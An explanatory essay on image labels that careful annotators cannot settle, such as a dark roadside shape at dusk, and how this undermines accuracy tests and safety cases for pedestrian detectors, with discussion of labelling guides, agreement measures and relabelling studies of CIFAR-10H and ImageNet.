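# Images whose correct label people cannot settle, and what they mean for safety assurance

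## Image labels and why safety checks depend on them

An image classifier is a program that assigns a class name, such as "pedestrian", to a picture. Developers train it on pictures that people have labelled, and measure its accuracy by comparing its answers with people's labels for other pictures. This works for most pictures because anyone can tell what they show, but for some, even careful and competent people cannot say which label is right. For example, a frame from a car's front camera at dusk might show a dark upright shape, a few pixels wide, at the roadside far ahead. The shape may be a person or a post, and no one can tell which from the frame. A pedestrian detector must still produce an output for that frame, which raises the questions of what the output should be and how anyone could check it.

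Some images in real street datasets have undecided labels, meaning that competent annotators (the people who assign labels, usually with a written labelling guide) cannot settle the label from the image and the guide, even with care and time. This can happen because the image lacks the evidence or because the class definition does not cover the case. *Ambiguous Annotations* (Schwirten, Scholz and colleagues, 2024) shows an example from a European dataset, in which a figure is so hard to see that nobody can tell for certain whether it is a person without following it through neighbouring frames.

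### What a classifier and a detector compute

Most image classifiers are neural networks, functions with many adjustable numbers that training tunes until the outputs fit the labelled examples. The input is a grid of pixel values and the output is one score per class. The usual last step, softmax, turns the raw scores x₁, …, xₙ into the values exp(xᵢ) / Σₖ exp(xₖ) (Albarghouthi, 2021, *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*). These lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1, so they look like probabilities. The program then returns the class with the largest value. It returns "person" whether "person" gets 0.8 and "post" 0.2, or the two get 0.51 and 0.49. Unless the designers add a way to abstain, the program assigns a class to every image, including the dark shape.

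A detector does the same for parts of an image. It outputs rectangles, called bounding boxes, each with a class and a confidence value. *From Failure to Alignment* (2026) uses a small braking system as its example. The detector passes pedestrian classifications and confidence levels to a controller, which brakes when a pedestrian is inside a set safety threshold. The class can also affect where the software expects the object to go next. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025) quotes the finding that, in a fatal crash, self-driving software classed a pedestrian as an unknown object, then a vehicle, then a bicycle, with varying forecasts of the pedestrian's path.

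### How labels become ground truth

Ground truth is the answer against which testers score a classifier's output. It is usually a label that annotators produced, although the name suggests a fact about the street. The example from Schwirten and colleagues comes from EuroCity Persons, a collection of over 47,300 images from 31 cities. *The EuroCity Persons Dataset* (Braun, Krebs and colleagues, 2018) describes how the images were labelled. Annotators drew a tight box by hand around every visible person, guessed the full extent of anyone partly hidden, and recorded whether the person was walking or riding. Box sides had to be accurate to two pixels. Missed people and boxes drawn where there was no person each had to stay within 1% of the number annotated. A separate team checked the work, and the two teams passed it back and forth where needed until they had a consolidated result.

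A scoring program then pairs detected boxes with ground-truth boxes. Two boxes can be paired if the area they share, divided by the total area they cover, exceeds 0.5. An unpaired ground-truth box is a miss, and an unpaired detection is a false positive. The miss rate is the number of misses divided by the number of ground-truth boxes.

The guide did cover doubtful shapes. Annotators marked an "ignore region" when a person was under 20 pixels tall, when they doubted that the object belonged to the class, or when they could not separate the members of a group. Whether a detector reports an object in such a region does not affect its score. The dataset has about 95,500 ignore regions and about 218,500 pedestrians, but the count of ignore regions is not broken down by reason. This is a reasonable way to run a benchmark, but it means that the score does not measure what a detector does with the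 dark shape.

Relabeling a test set can change one model's measured accuracy by more than ten points and barely change another's. In *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026) had annotators relabel 31,250 images from ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes with one label per image. The annotators could give each image several labels or none. They saw the top 20 model predictions as a reminder of the class list, and used a group chat to refine class definitions and discuss hard cases. On the new labels, PaliGemma 2's score rose from 37.1% to 47.9%, while the score of EVA-02, which had been trained on ImageNet's own labels, went from 90.1% to 90.0%. The annotators found that no class on the list applied to 1,345 of the images (4.3%). Kisel and colleagues count any answer on those images as correct, which adds 4.3 points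 to every model's new score.

How opinions are combined matters too. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) cites a study of retinal images in which the same model made 30% fewer errors when three specialists adjudicated the labels than when the labels were a majority vote of the same three specialists.

### Why "contains a pedestrian" has no specification

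A specification states which outputs are acceptable for which inputs. Verification means showing, by proof or by testing, that a component meets its specification. For ordinary software, both can be exact. Given a list of numbers, a sorting routine must return the same numbers, each as often as before, in an order b₁ ≤ b₂ ≤ … ≤ bₙ. A tester can check any output against these two conditions without using judgement, and a proof can cover all lists at once. Albarghouthi traces proofs of this kind to 1949, when Alan Turing showed that a small program always stops and returns the factorial of its input. Turing proved a lemma for each instruction and then combined the lemmas.

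Nobody has a comparable condition on pixel values that holds for exactly those images that contain a pedestrian. Albarghouthi's view is that engineers turn to deep learning for such tasks because they cannot define them mathematically. Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022), in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, point out the awkward consequence: the inability to write clear requirements is the reason for using machine learning in the first place, and verification needs requirements all the same. (Their own proposal takes human performance as the baseline.)

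In *Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, Huang, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2016) identified the main difficulty as the fact that image classification tasks "do not have a formal specification in the usual sense". They used human judgement as the ideal instead, so a classifier should match human perception and the labels a human assigns. In their notation, a function f from images to class labels represents human perception, and the network is a second function that approximates f from a finite set of labelled examples.

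They went on to verify something narrower. For a single image x, they take a region of nearby images that a human could not tell apart from x and search it exhaustively, in small steps, for an image that the network classifies differently. If there is none, the decision at x counts as safe. This gives real guarantees without any definition of "pedestrian". But f is a function, so it has exactly one value for every image, and nobody can supply its value for the dark shape. A network that outputs "post" for the shape and all its near-copies passes the check whether or not someone is standing there.

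In *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2019) wanted to prove that a network which guides steering never suggests a sharp left when the road bends strongly to the right. The output condition is a simple inequality, but it is practically impossible to write "road strongly bends to the right" as constraints on pixels. So they assumed an oracle, such as a human, who can say whether any image has this property, and trained a small network on the oracle's answers to use in place of a definition. They could then prove, conditionally, that a network from Audi never suggests steering far left on a right-hand bend, but not that it never suggests going straight. If the small network misses right-hand bends with probability γ, the guarantee holds only with probability 1 − γ. This still assumes that the oracle has an answer for every image,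 though people can hesitate over whether a bend is "strong".

The gap was still open in 2026. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) says that safety analysis of systems with machine-learning modules is hard because those modules lack specifications, and adds that unit tests and modular design depend on specifications too. It uses "perception contracts", which give, for each true state of the system, a set of outputs that includes everything the perception module may report in that state. These contracts help where engineers can establish the true state without looking at the image.

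### Undecided labels and undecidable problems

"Undecidable" has a separate technical meaning in computability theory, the study of what algorithms can and cannot compute. A problem in that field is a yes-or-no question over infinitely many inputs, with a definite answer for each. The problem is undecidable if no algorithm gives the right answer for every input. The basic example in *Turing or Cantor* (2026) is the language of the universal Turing machine, where the problem is to determine whether a given program accepts a given input.

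The dark shape is hard to classify because people have no definite answer for it, not because algorithms fall short. A colour image of 752 by 480 pixels, with 256 levels in each of three channels, can take 256^1,082,880 different forms. That number is enormous but finite, so if someone could supply the right label for each form, a lookup table could do the classifying. Undecidability results assume the precision that is missing here. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) examines an argument by Alfonseca and colleagues that no algorithm can pick out the machines that never harm humans, and notes that the argument assumes a sufficiently precise notion of harm.

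### From the class to the safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. Regulators now ask for similar arguments. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) describes the UN rules of June 2026 as built around a safety-case approach.

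*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) presents a complete example of a safety case for the machine-learning component of SMIRK, an emergency braking system that exists only in a simulator. The top requirement is that SMIRK brake if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. The developers translated this into numerical requirements for the component that recognises pedestrians, including an accuracy of 93% within 80 metres and a false negative rate of at most 7% within 50 metres. They needed labels to compute these percentages, so they also required that all pedestrians in the data be "correctly labeled". Testers then run the component on verification data, and the safety case cites the results. The AMLAS guidance forbids the model's developers from seeing this data in advance.

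In a project that uses real photographs, the safety requirement refers to a class, human judgement fixes the class, the test compares outputs with human labels, and the safety case cites the test. If people cannot decide on the class, the second step fails, because "correctly labeled" then has no meaning for that image. *Unanswerable Questions about Images and Texts* (2021) describes a task as a relation between inputs and good outputs. The usual assumption is that every reasonable input has at least one good output, but for the dark shape, nobody can say whether "person" or "post" is a good output. A project could declare the image unreasonable and drop it from the task, but cars would still encounter such shapes at dusk.

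The break is easy to overlook, because the later steps still run. Suppose a test set holds 1,000 objects, of which 30 have undecided labels, and annotators under instructions to choose have guessed at those 30. A classifier gets 920 of the other 970 right. Its measured accuracy can then come out anywhere from 92% to 95%, depending on how the guesses fell, and a requirement of 93% sits inside that range. (The numbers are invented; the threshold is SMIRK's.)

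Either default answer can cause harm. SMIRK's hazard analysis rates a missed pedestrian as very severe, but also notes that braking for something that is not a pedestrian can kill, and that the driver would have no chance to counteract it. The "if and only if" in the top requirement covers both errors.

SMIRK avoids this problem because its ground truth comes from the simulator. The developers generated 4,928 scenarios with pedestrians and 100 with cones, boxes and similar shapes, and the software recorded where it had placed each figure. A pedestrian 100 metres away is still labelled a pedestrian, however few pixels show. But the evidence covers only eight catalogue figures, one at a time, on country roads in clear daylight. On real roads, tracking an object until it is close enough to recognise could also settle its label, but Schwirten and colleagues note that public datasets usually omit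 such information and recording teams do not always capture it.

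## Why people cannot settle some labels

The label for the dark shape at the roadside is undecided because two careful annotators could study the frame at length, with the labelling guide open, and still have no grounds for choosing "person" over "post". Whether a label is undecided depends on the guide as well as the image, so the same image can have a settled label under one guide and an undecided label under another. It does not depend on how annotators vote. If five annotators all guess "post", the label is still undecided. Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) point out in *Data Annotation as Measurement* that annotators can agree because they all read unclear instructions in the same way.

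### Wrong labels, hard images and crowded images

Some doubtful labels are label noise, which means that a correct label exists but an annotator gave a different one, for example because they were tired. For *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (2026), Volkov, Kisel and colleagues relabelled all 50,000 images in ImageNet's validation set from scratch and found that about 12% of the original labels were incorrect. One photograph labelled "pier" shows a suspension bridge and a cliff, an error that a second look is enough to correct.

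Other images are only hard to label. One photograph in the same collection was labeled "Saharan horned viper" but shows a sidewinder, which looks almost identical to a non-expert. The annotators confirmed this by tracing the photograph to a wildlife biologist in Utah. If a snake specialist could have identified the species from the picture, the label was hard but not undecided. Otherwise, the picture lacked the evidence, and the annotators needed its origin to settle the label.

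A crowded image raises a different problem. A photograph of a barbershop also shows a vase, a wall clock and a television reflected in the mirror. Nobody doubts what is there, but a format with one label per image forces a choice. In ImageNet, the search query that had retrieved the photograph usually made that choice. Volkov and colleagues found more than one valid label for 33.3% of the images, and the difficulty goes away once annotators may give several. (They still had to decide how many. At first they asked for every visible object, but some objects covered only a few dozen pixels, so the labels depended on how hard each annotator looked. They then limited the task to objects that a viewer notices immediately.)

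| Problem | Example | What settles the label |
|---|---|---|
| Label noise | A suspension bridge with the label "pier" | A second look |
| Hard image | A sidewinder that resembles a horned viper | More time or a more skilled annotator |
| Several objects, one label allowed | A barbershop with a clock and a television | Permission to give several labels |
| Image-based ambiguity | The dark shape at dusk | A sharper image, the next video frames or a visit to the scene |
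| Definition-based ambiguity | A construction worker, if the guide defines "pedestrian" loosely | A clearer rule |

Only the last two rows describe undecided labels. Harvey and colleagues, who reviewed 132 publications and interviewed ten people from annotation projects, make the same distinction. They use "impossibility" for cases where the data lack the necessary information and "ambiguity" for cases where the instructions lack it, and they separate both from annotators' errors. Errors call for feedback or retraining, ambiguity for better instructions, and impossibility for reprocessing or filtering the data. They cite a finding that managers often treat all low-agreement labels as errors and refuse to pay the annotators, which doesn't fix blurred images or incomplete instructions.

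In practice, it is easy to mistake a label that people cannot settle for an annotation error. Saeeda, Mohamad and colleagues (2025), in *Data Annotation Quality Problems in AI-Enabled Perception System Development*, sorted the car industry's annotation problems into 18 types. Their example of a "wrong class label" is a vehicle that different people might label a car, a truck or a van. If the annotation guide does not define the boundary between vans and trucks, none of these people has made a mistake.

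### When the image lacks the evidence

Schwirten and colleagues list the usual reasons people cannot settle a label in street scenes: distance, blur, low contrast, bad weather, and other objects in the way. They expect some of these problems in any footage from a car outside controlled conditions. Asking more people does not always help. For *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026), annotators gave most objects 11 labels each, and the researchers raised the total to 33 where at least one annotator had answered "can't solve". The top classes tied for under 1% of the boxes in each of four datasets. This is a strict criterion because it excludes near-ties, such as a vote of 17 to 16. The tied examples include small or half-hidden objects, and the paper attributes some of the ties to the visual content rather than to annotation noise.

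Even a sharp image can lack the evidence needed to settle its label. Volkov and colleagues show two photographs of white cream on skin. In one, a festival in the background suggests body paint, and in the other, a beach and a bikini suggest sunscreen. They concede that either substance could be in either photograph and that the label is an educated guess. More pixels would only show the same cream in more detail. The next few seconds of video might show a bottle, and a person at the scene could ask.

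Whether a label is undecided depends partly on what annotators are allowed to look at. If they can step forward through a video until a dark shape walks past the camera and is clearly a person, they can label it "person" in every earlier frame too. Those labels are correct, but a classifier that receives only the first frame still cannot work out the label, because that frame doesn't contain enough information.

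### The foot on the ground

Definition-based ambiguity remains even when everything is clearly visible. Labelling guides often separate pedestrians from riders by what the person is doing. Someone walking or standing is a pedestrian, and someone on a moving bicycle is a rider. Schwirten and colleagues explain that a person pushing a bicycle therefore counts as a pedestrian, because they are walking. But a cyclist sitting on the saddle at a red light fits neither definition, since she is not walking or, strictly speaking, standing, and her bicycle is not moving. Because this case is so common, many guides add a rule that anyone with at least one foot on the ground is a pedestrian.

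The rule works when the feet are visible. A person holding a bicycle with one foot on the road is a pedestrian, and a person with both feet on the vehicle is a rider. But Schwirten and colleagues also show four figures that are hard to label under the rule. One has a barely visible foot on the ground, another has a left foot that may or may not touch the road, and for the other two it is unclear whether the person is on a vehicle at all. The rule replaces the question of what counts as riding with the question of where the feet are, which the image may not show. This is a partial improvement, because another frame could now settle the label.

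The guide could include a further rule that anyone whose legs are not both visible is a rider. This would settle more labels and make them more consistent, but less accurate, because some of the "riders" would be people pushing bicycles behind parked cars. The foot rule has the same weakness to a lesser degree. Under that rule, the cyclist at the lights becomes a pedestrian when her foot touches the road and a rider again when she pushes off, although software that predicts her path from her class would do better to treat her as a rider throughout.

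Extra rules can also cause errors. Schwirten and colleagues argue that no finite set of rules covers every imaginable case, and that annotators eventually cannot remember all the rules while they work. *RE for AI in Practice* (Saeeda, Mohamad and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 20 specialists from six companies and four research organisations. One of them, a data scientist, called it contradictory to want guidelines that are concise and also cover every detail. In Saeeda and colleagues' other paper, which draws on the same group of specialists, a perception expert complains that annotators should not have to read 140 pages. These are practitioners' experiences, not measurements of how a guide's length affects its error rate, but it is hard to see how anyone could apply 140 pages consistently to thousands of images.

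### Posters, mannequins, wheelchairs and scooters

Czarnecki and Salay (2018), in *Towards a Framework to Manage Perceptual Uncertainty for Safe Automated Driving*, define a pedestrian as a person within a road who is "neither a vehicle occupant nor a rider". This sensible definition makes a construction worker on foot in the road a pedestrian, which answers a question that Saeeda and colleagues give as an example of vague requirements. But annotators must now decide whether someone waiting at the kerb is "within a road".

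A person on a poster is not a person, so the definition excludes the poster. A guide for general photographs might include it, since most people would say the poster shows a person. Volkov and colleagues faced the same problem when deciding whether a toy gun is a gun and whether a face in a mirror is a face. They kept the class name and added a tag: "rendition" for toys, drawings and sculptures, and "reflection" for objects in mirrors or water. The two tags have different consequences for a car, because a person's reflection in a shop window means a real person is nearby, while a poster of a person does not.

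The same tag would fit a mannequin, as long as the annotator can see that it is one. This is usually easy when the mannequin is in a shop window ten metres away. At eighty metres, beside an open door, a mannequin may look the same as a waiting customer, and the annotator again lacks the evidence to decide the label.

A person in a wheelchair usually has both feet on the footrests. If a wheelchair is a vehicle, the foot rule makes this person a rider, and it makes someone who pushes the chair along with one foot a pedestrian. Whoever wrote the rule probably did not intend this, because they had bicycles in mind. Some competent annotators would follow the wording and others the purpose, so the label stays undecided until the guide mentions wheelchairs. A child on a kick scooter is a problem even if annotators follow the wording exactly. The child is a pedestrian during each push and a rider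 during each glide, and can change class several times in a few seconds of ordinary riding.

### Seven factors behind uncertain perception

Czarnecki and Salay list seven factors that make a trained perception system uncertain about the true state of the road, but only some of them produce labels that people cannot settle.

| Factor | What it covers | Does it produce undecided labels? |
|---|---|---|
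| Conceptual uncertainty | People interpret the class definition differently | Yes, definition-based |
| Development coverage | Training and test data omit relevant situations | No |
| Situation or scenario uncertainty | Distance, darkness, clutter or obstacles hide the object | Yes, image-based |
| Sensor properties | Resolution, range, noise or placement limit what the sensor records | Yes, image-based |
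| Labelling uncertainty | Annotators disagree or make slips | No, but undecided labels show up here, mixed with noise |
| Model uncertainty | Nobody knows exactly what the model has learned | No |
| Operational domain uncertainty | Situations or sensors in use differ from those in training | No |

The factors affect one another. An unclear concept makes labels less certain and leaves developers unsure which situations to collect. This can reduce the coverage of the training data, which makes the model less certain. A developer who sees only the final confidence value cannot tell whether a low number comes from a poor definition, a dirty lens or a lack of night-time examples.

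Czarnecki and Salay propose to express the resulting uncertainty by giving each possible state of the world a probability, meaning the credibility that this state is the true one. This works well for the dark shape, which is either a person or a post, but less well for the construction worker. An observer can know everything about the worker's position, clothing and movements and still not know whether to write "pedestrian", and there is no further fact about the street for a probability to describe. A value of 0.5 could mean that half of such shapes turn out to be people, or that half of the annotators label this worker a pedestrian. A better camera would help only in the first case.

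### The image, the rater and the question

Parrish, Hao and colleagues (2024), in *Is a picture of a bird a bird?*, studied these causes on a larger scale. Ten participants in an open challenge searched a public image collection for pictures that a machine had probably labelled wrongly. They could choose from 23 classes, such as "bird", "chopsticks" and "nurse", and produced 10,668 distinct image-label pairs. For each pair, 19 paid raters (seven in the United States, seven in India and five in Canada) answered that the label applied, that it did not, or that they were unsure. In a second task, 14 raters from the United States and India saw 8,326 of the pairs together with a machine's answer and said whether that answer was right.

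The researchers combined the two sets of answers and counted a pair as clear if at least 66% of the raters gave the same answer, yes or no. By this measure, 40.3% of the pairs were a clear yes, 21.2% were a clear no, and 38.5% were ambiguous. The proportion of ambiguous pairs varied widely between classes. It was 67 of 877 for "chopsticks", 1,433 of 2,781 for "bird", and 187 of 215 for "coach".

Parrish and colleagues trace the disagreement to three sources, one of which is the image and its label. One picture does not show whether a festive meal is a Thanksgiving dinner, and another whether people in white coats are physicians. A visit to the scene would settle both questions. Raters also disagreed over whether "bird" covers paintings, a team mascot or a whole roast chicken. A visit would not resolve that disagreement, because it is about the meaning of the word. The study groups both kinds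 of doubt together, although they need different remedies.

Raters may also disagree about a label because of their backgrounds. For one artistic depiction of a bird, most American raters said it was a bird, most Canadian raters said it was not, and every Indian rater was unsure. The researchers recorded only the raters' country, so it is unclear which part of their background mattered. If each group is confident in its own reading, the labeling guide does not specify which reading to use, and the ambiguity is definition-based.

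How the task was phrased mattered most. Of the pairs that appeared in both tasks, 35.8% changed category. Only 15 switched between a clear yes and a clear no, while 1,561 went from ambiguous to a clear yes. After differences between individual raters were removed, task, class and country together explained about 16% of the remaining variation. Task by itself accounted for 7.9 percentage points, class for 5.7 and country for 1.0. Rewording the question does not change what an image shows, so some of the apparent ambiguity in a single round of votes comes from the question.

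These figures do not show how many labels people cannot settle. The participants chose images because they were difficult, and the raters in the first task had no special training. *Is a picture of a bird a bird* (Parrish, Laszlo and Aroyo, 2023), an earlier version of the study, reports that raters spent an average of 5.6 seconds on each pair. With a written guide and ten minutes, they might have settled many of the 4,104 ambiguous pairs. A one-line rule about paintings would probably have settled many of the bird images.

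### What metrologists call it

In metrology, the science of measurement, *A metrological framework for uncertainty evaluation in machine learning classification models* (Bilson, Cox and colleagues, 2025) names "class assignment uncertainty" as one of five sources of uncertainty in a classifier's prediction. It arises when objects of two or more classes each have a nonzero probability of producing the same input. Bilson and colleagues stress that this uncertainty depends on the choice of input variables. If a single camera image could show either a person or a post, a radar reading or a later frame might distinguish them, but a better model given only that image could not.

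This closely matches image-based ambiguity, but it does not cover the cyclist at the lights, because it assumes that every object belongs to some class before anyone observes it. The cyclist case is closer to "definitional uncertainty", the International Vocabulary of Metrology (VIM) term for the part of measurement uncertainty that comes from limited detail in the definition of the quantity being measured. For example, a steel rod expands when it warms up, so if the definition of its length does not give a temperature, the rod has no single length to the nearest micrometre, however good the instrument is.

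The comparison has limits. An engineer can often ignore an incomplete definition of length because it usually leaves only a narrow range of values, but an incomplete definition of "pedestrian" leaves two class names, which cannot be nearly equal as two lengths can. The vocabulary's third edition also restricts the word "measurement" to quantities, which excludes nominal properties such as colour or species. Bilson and colleagues report that metrologists were still discussing a chapter on such properties for the fourth edition and had not agreed on how to express uncertainty about them.

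### Can better rules remove the problem?

A clearer rule can settle any single case where the ambiguity comes from a definition. For example, a labeling guide can state that wheelchair users count as pedestrians. Removing this kind of ambiguity from a whole class is harder, partly because people have to think of a case before they can write a rule for it.

Wang, Stretcu and colleagues (2025), in *Agile Deliberation*, built a system at Google to help people define vague categories. The user starts with a loose idea, such as "healthy food", and a language model splits it into smaller categories, which the user accepts or rejects. The system then searches for borderline images, such as salads with creamy dressing, and the user labels them and explains why. The system uses these comments to draft several new definitions and keeps the one whose classifier agrees best with all the labels the user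 has given so far. It then fetches another batch of images.

Nine people each tried this system on one concept and searched for borderline images by hand on another, in 18 sessions of about an hour and a half. Afterwards they labelled 200 new images, and the researchers compared these labels with the classifier's answers using the F₁ score. This score combines the share of the classifier's positive answers that are right with the share of actual positives that it finds, and equals 1 for perfect agreement. With the system, the score rose from 0.48 to 0.58 for "healthy food" and from 0.48 to 0.59 for "paid to play", a type of misleading advertisement. With the search by hand, it fell from 0.82 to 0.79 for "healthy food" and rose from 0.43 to 0.51 for "paid to play".

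Refining definitions through examples helps, but scores near 0.6 are far from a settled boundary. The gap has several possible causes, including classifiers misapplying good definitions and people departing from their own rules. The averages are also rough, with only four or five people per concept and method. The interviews are better evidence of whether people can settle the labels. One participant who searched by hand said, "sometimes I don't know what is the borderline for my definitions." Professional moderators also said that finding truly borderline images was slow and much harder than drafting a first definition.

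Volkov and colleagues had the same experience with ImageNet. They had expected earlier studies of its flaws to let them write reliable guidelines in advance, but questions in the group chat kept exposing new edge cases. They revised definitions and added tags partway through, then began a second pass over images they had already labelled. One industry specialist was more pessimistic, telling Saeeda and colleagues that the more you try to pin edge cases down, "the more [coverage for] exceptions you uncover."

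*A Data Annotation Requirements Representation and Specification (DARS)* (2025) sets out separate requirements for standard scenarios, edge cases and exceptions that may make the data unusable for ordinary training. Annotators must flag ambiguous frames, engineers and the annotation company discuss them in weekly calls, and each revision of the guide gets a version number. This process can settle the cases that turn up, but labels made under version 1.0 may be wrong under version 1.1 unless someone updates them.

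A catch-all rule, such as labelling every doubtful case "pedestrian", does not remove the need for more rules, because annotators would still have to agree on which cases are doubtful, and that boundary is no sharper than the old one. New rules are often vague too. If a light drizzle of cream is acceptable on a healthy salad, someone has to say how much cream is a drizzle. Philosophical theories of vagueness address this kind of question. A team could also let its lead annotator decide every open case. That always produces a label, but these labels record one person's choices, so a tester who compares a classifier with them learns how well it predicts that person.

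How much rules can settle also depends on what they have to cover. ImageNet's validation set is fixed at 50,000 images, and Volkov and colleagues expect only minor refinements from their second pass. A labeling guide for such a collection can eventually cover every image except those that lack the evidence needed to apply the rules. But a car encounters people and vehicles that were in no collection. A guide written before electric scooters were common could have covered every image its writers had without settling how to label a person standing on a scooter.

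## How often annotators disagree, and what their disagreement shows

A dataset usually holds one class name per object, so nobody can tell from the labels alone which objects a careful annotator could not label with certainty. The usual way to find out is to have several people label the same image independently and count how many give each answer. The counts are hard to interpret because people also disagree when one of them makes a mistake.

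### From votes to numbers

The simplest measure of disagreement is the vote share. If eight of ten annotators label a dark shape "person" and two label it "post", the shares are 0.8 and 0.2. A team that keeps both shares, instead of recording only "person", has a soft label, a distribution over classes.

Entropy condenses the shares into one number. Singh and Pakrashi (2026), in *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?*, use the version

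H = −(1 / log K) Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ

where K is the number of available classes and pᵢ is the share of votes for class i. H is 0 when everyone agrees and 1 when the votes spread evenly over all K classes. With two classes, a split of 8 to 2 gives 0.72. With ten classes the same split gives only 0.22, because of the division by log K, even if the other eight classes are absurd for that image. An even split between "cat" and "dog" in a ten-class dataset gives just 0.30, so a low value doesn't always mean that people nearly agreed.

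For a whole dataset, teams more often report a coefficient that corrects for agreement by chance. The standard one for two annotators is Cohen's kappa:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the proportion of items on which the two annotators agree, and pₑ is the proportion on which they would agree if each assigned classes at random but used each class as often as before. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), people generally consider kappa values above 0.6 acceptable, and values above 0.8 show strong agreement.

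The correction matters most for rare classes. Suppose two annotators each look at 1,000 image crops and label 50 of them "person", but only 5 crops get that label from both. They agree on 910 crops, so pₒ is 0.91. But pₑ is 0.05² + 0.95² = 0.905, so κ is only about 0.05. Although the annotators agree on 91% of the crops, they rarely agree on which ones show a person. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026), which examines how researchers evaluate AI agents, found five papers that still reported only the raw percentage.

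Krippendorff's alpha works for any number of annotators and can be calculated when some answers are missing. It equals 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ, where Dₒ is the observed disagreement and Dₑ is the disagreement expected by chance (*Metric Hub*, 2026). *Assessing Data Quality of Annotations with Krippendorff Alpha* (2019) extends alpha to bounding boxes and gives 0.67 as the customary threshold for good agreement and 0.8 for very good. It also recalculates alpha with each annotator left out in turn, to see who lowers it. An annotator who lowers alpha may be careless or the only one who noticed a problem.

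A coefficient can also be high when annotators disagree about most of the images. For *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration*, Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio (2026) recruited 480 people to relabel images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and Ambiguous-MNIST, whose images come from a neural network that blends two digits into one. About six people judged each image. On Ambiguous-MNIST, alpha was 0.835, above the threshold for very good agreement, yet the annotators were unanimous on only 19.5% of the images. *Counting on Consensus* (2026) recommends treating such coefficients as context-dependent indicators of reliability, not as absolute measures of quality.

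### An ambiguity score for single objects

Schwirten and colleagues needed a number for each object, and one that took account of people who could not tell. Their question was whether the object is a human being, and the possible answers were "yes", "no" and "?". With n answers in total, the score (called A here, to keep it apart from Krippendorff's alpha) is

A = 1 − γ · 2 · |n_yes / (n − n_?) − 1/2|, where γ = 1 − n_?/n

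and A is 1 if every answer is "?".

Suppose ten annotators give 6 yes, 2 no and 2 "?". Of the eight who gave a definite answer, the share who said yes is 6/8 = 0.75. This is 0.25 away from an even split, and doubling that distance gives 0.5. The factor γ is 1 − 2/10 = 0.8, so A = 1 − 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6.

The formula simplifies to A = 1 − |n_yes − n_no| / n, which makes it easier to see what the score leaves out:

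| Yes | No | Cannot tell | Ambiguity score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 | 2 | 0 | 0.4 |
| 6 | 2 | 2 | 0.6 |
| 7 | 3 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 0 | 6 | 0.6 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 1 |

A 5 to 5 split and ten "cannot tell" answers both get the maximum score, but for different reasons. In the first case, all ten people thought they knew the answer. They may have been looking at a clearly visible poster of a person, in which case one more rule in the labelling guide would get them to agree. In the second, nobody thought the image showed enough to decide, and a new rule is unlikely to help. The score alone can't distinguish these cases, so a project should also store the count for each of the three answers.

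Schwirten and colleagues call the measure a heuristic and credit it to an unpublished manuscript by Christopher Klugmann. EuroCity Persons has only one label per object, so they used a model to predict how annotators would have answered and calculated the scores from its predictions. High-scoring objects were more often hidden, and the share tagged as more than 80% covered peaked at a score of 0.79. This is what one would expect if much of the ambiguity in street scenes is image-based.

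### Fifty-one votes on a thumbnail

*Human uncertainty makes classification more robust* (Peterson, Battleday and colleagues, 2019) introduced CIFAR-10H, the best-known collection of repeated votes on images. It covers the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32-pixel colour photographs in ten classes, such as "cat", "deer" and "truck". Each of 2,571 paid participants sorted 200 images by clicking one of the ten class names, as quickly and accurately as possible. Every twentieth trial showed an obvious image, and the researchers removed the 14 people who got fewer than 75% of those right, leaving 511,400 judgments, or about 51 per image.

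Peterson and colleagues chose CIFAR-10 partly because tiny images make people's answers vary. They note that people make too few errors to study when photographs are sharp and classes are distinct. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026) likewise describes the ambiguous examples as typically low-resolution images that fit several classes. CIFAR-10H is a good source on image-based ambiguity, but its disagreement rates do not apply to ordinary photographs.

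Singh and Pakrashi found in 2026 that the 51 participants were unanimous on only 35.7% of the images, while eight classifiers agreed with one another on 83.5%. On 50.4% of the images, the classifiers were unanimous and the people were not. The paper describes these as images with multiple valid classifications, which is an overstatement because a single mistaken click breaks unanimity. If every image were perfectly clear and each person clicked the wrong name 2% of the time, all 51 would agree on 0.98⁵¹ of the images, or about 36%.

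Slips do not explain all of the disagreement. The second most common answers form sensible pairs, such as deer with horse and cat with dog, which random clicks would not produce. But strong splits are scarce. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) divided the images into ten bands by entropy and drew up to 200 from each. This yielded 1,103 images instead of 2,000, so at least five bands must have held fewer than 200.

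Another result from the same study by Singh and Pakrashi depends less on single votes. Across CIFAR-10H and a set of facial expressions, the rank correlation between a classifier's uncertainty and the entropy of the human votes was between 0.24 and 0.55. A team therefore cannot rely on its classifier's uncertainty alone to identify the images people find doubtful.

### ImageNet, relabelled again and again

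ImageNet's creators asked annotators whether a picture contained one given class, without showing them the alternatives. In *From ImageNet to Image Classification*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2020) asked the same question about 10,000 images, with about 14 candidate labels for each. For nearly 40% of the images, annotators accepted some other label at least as often as the official one. When new annotators saw the candidates side by side and had to choose, they picked far fewer labels. Much of the apparent doubt had come from how the question was asked, as Parrish and colleagues later found with birds and chopsticks. Some class names, such as "rifle" and "assault rifle", were also hard to tell apart in any format.

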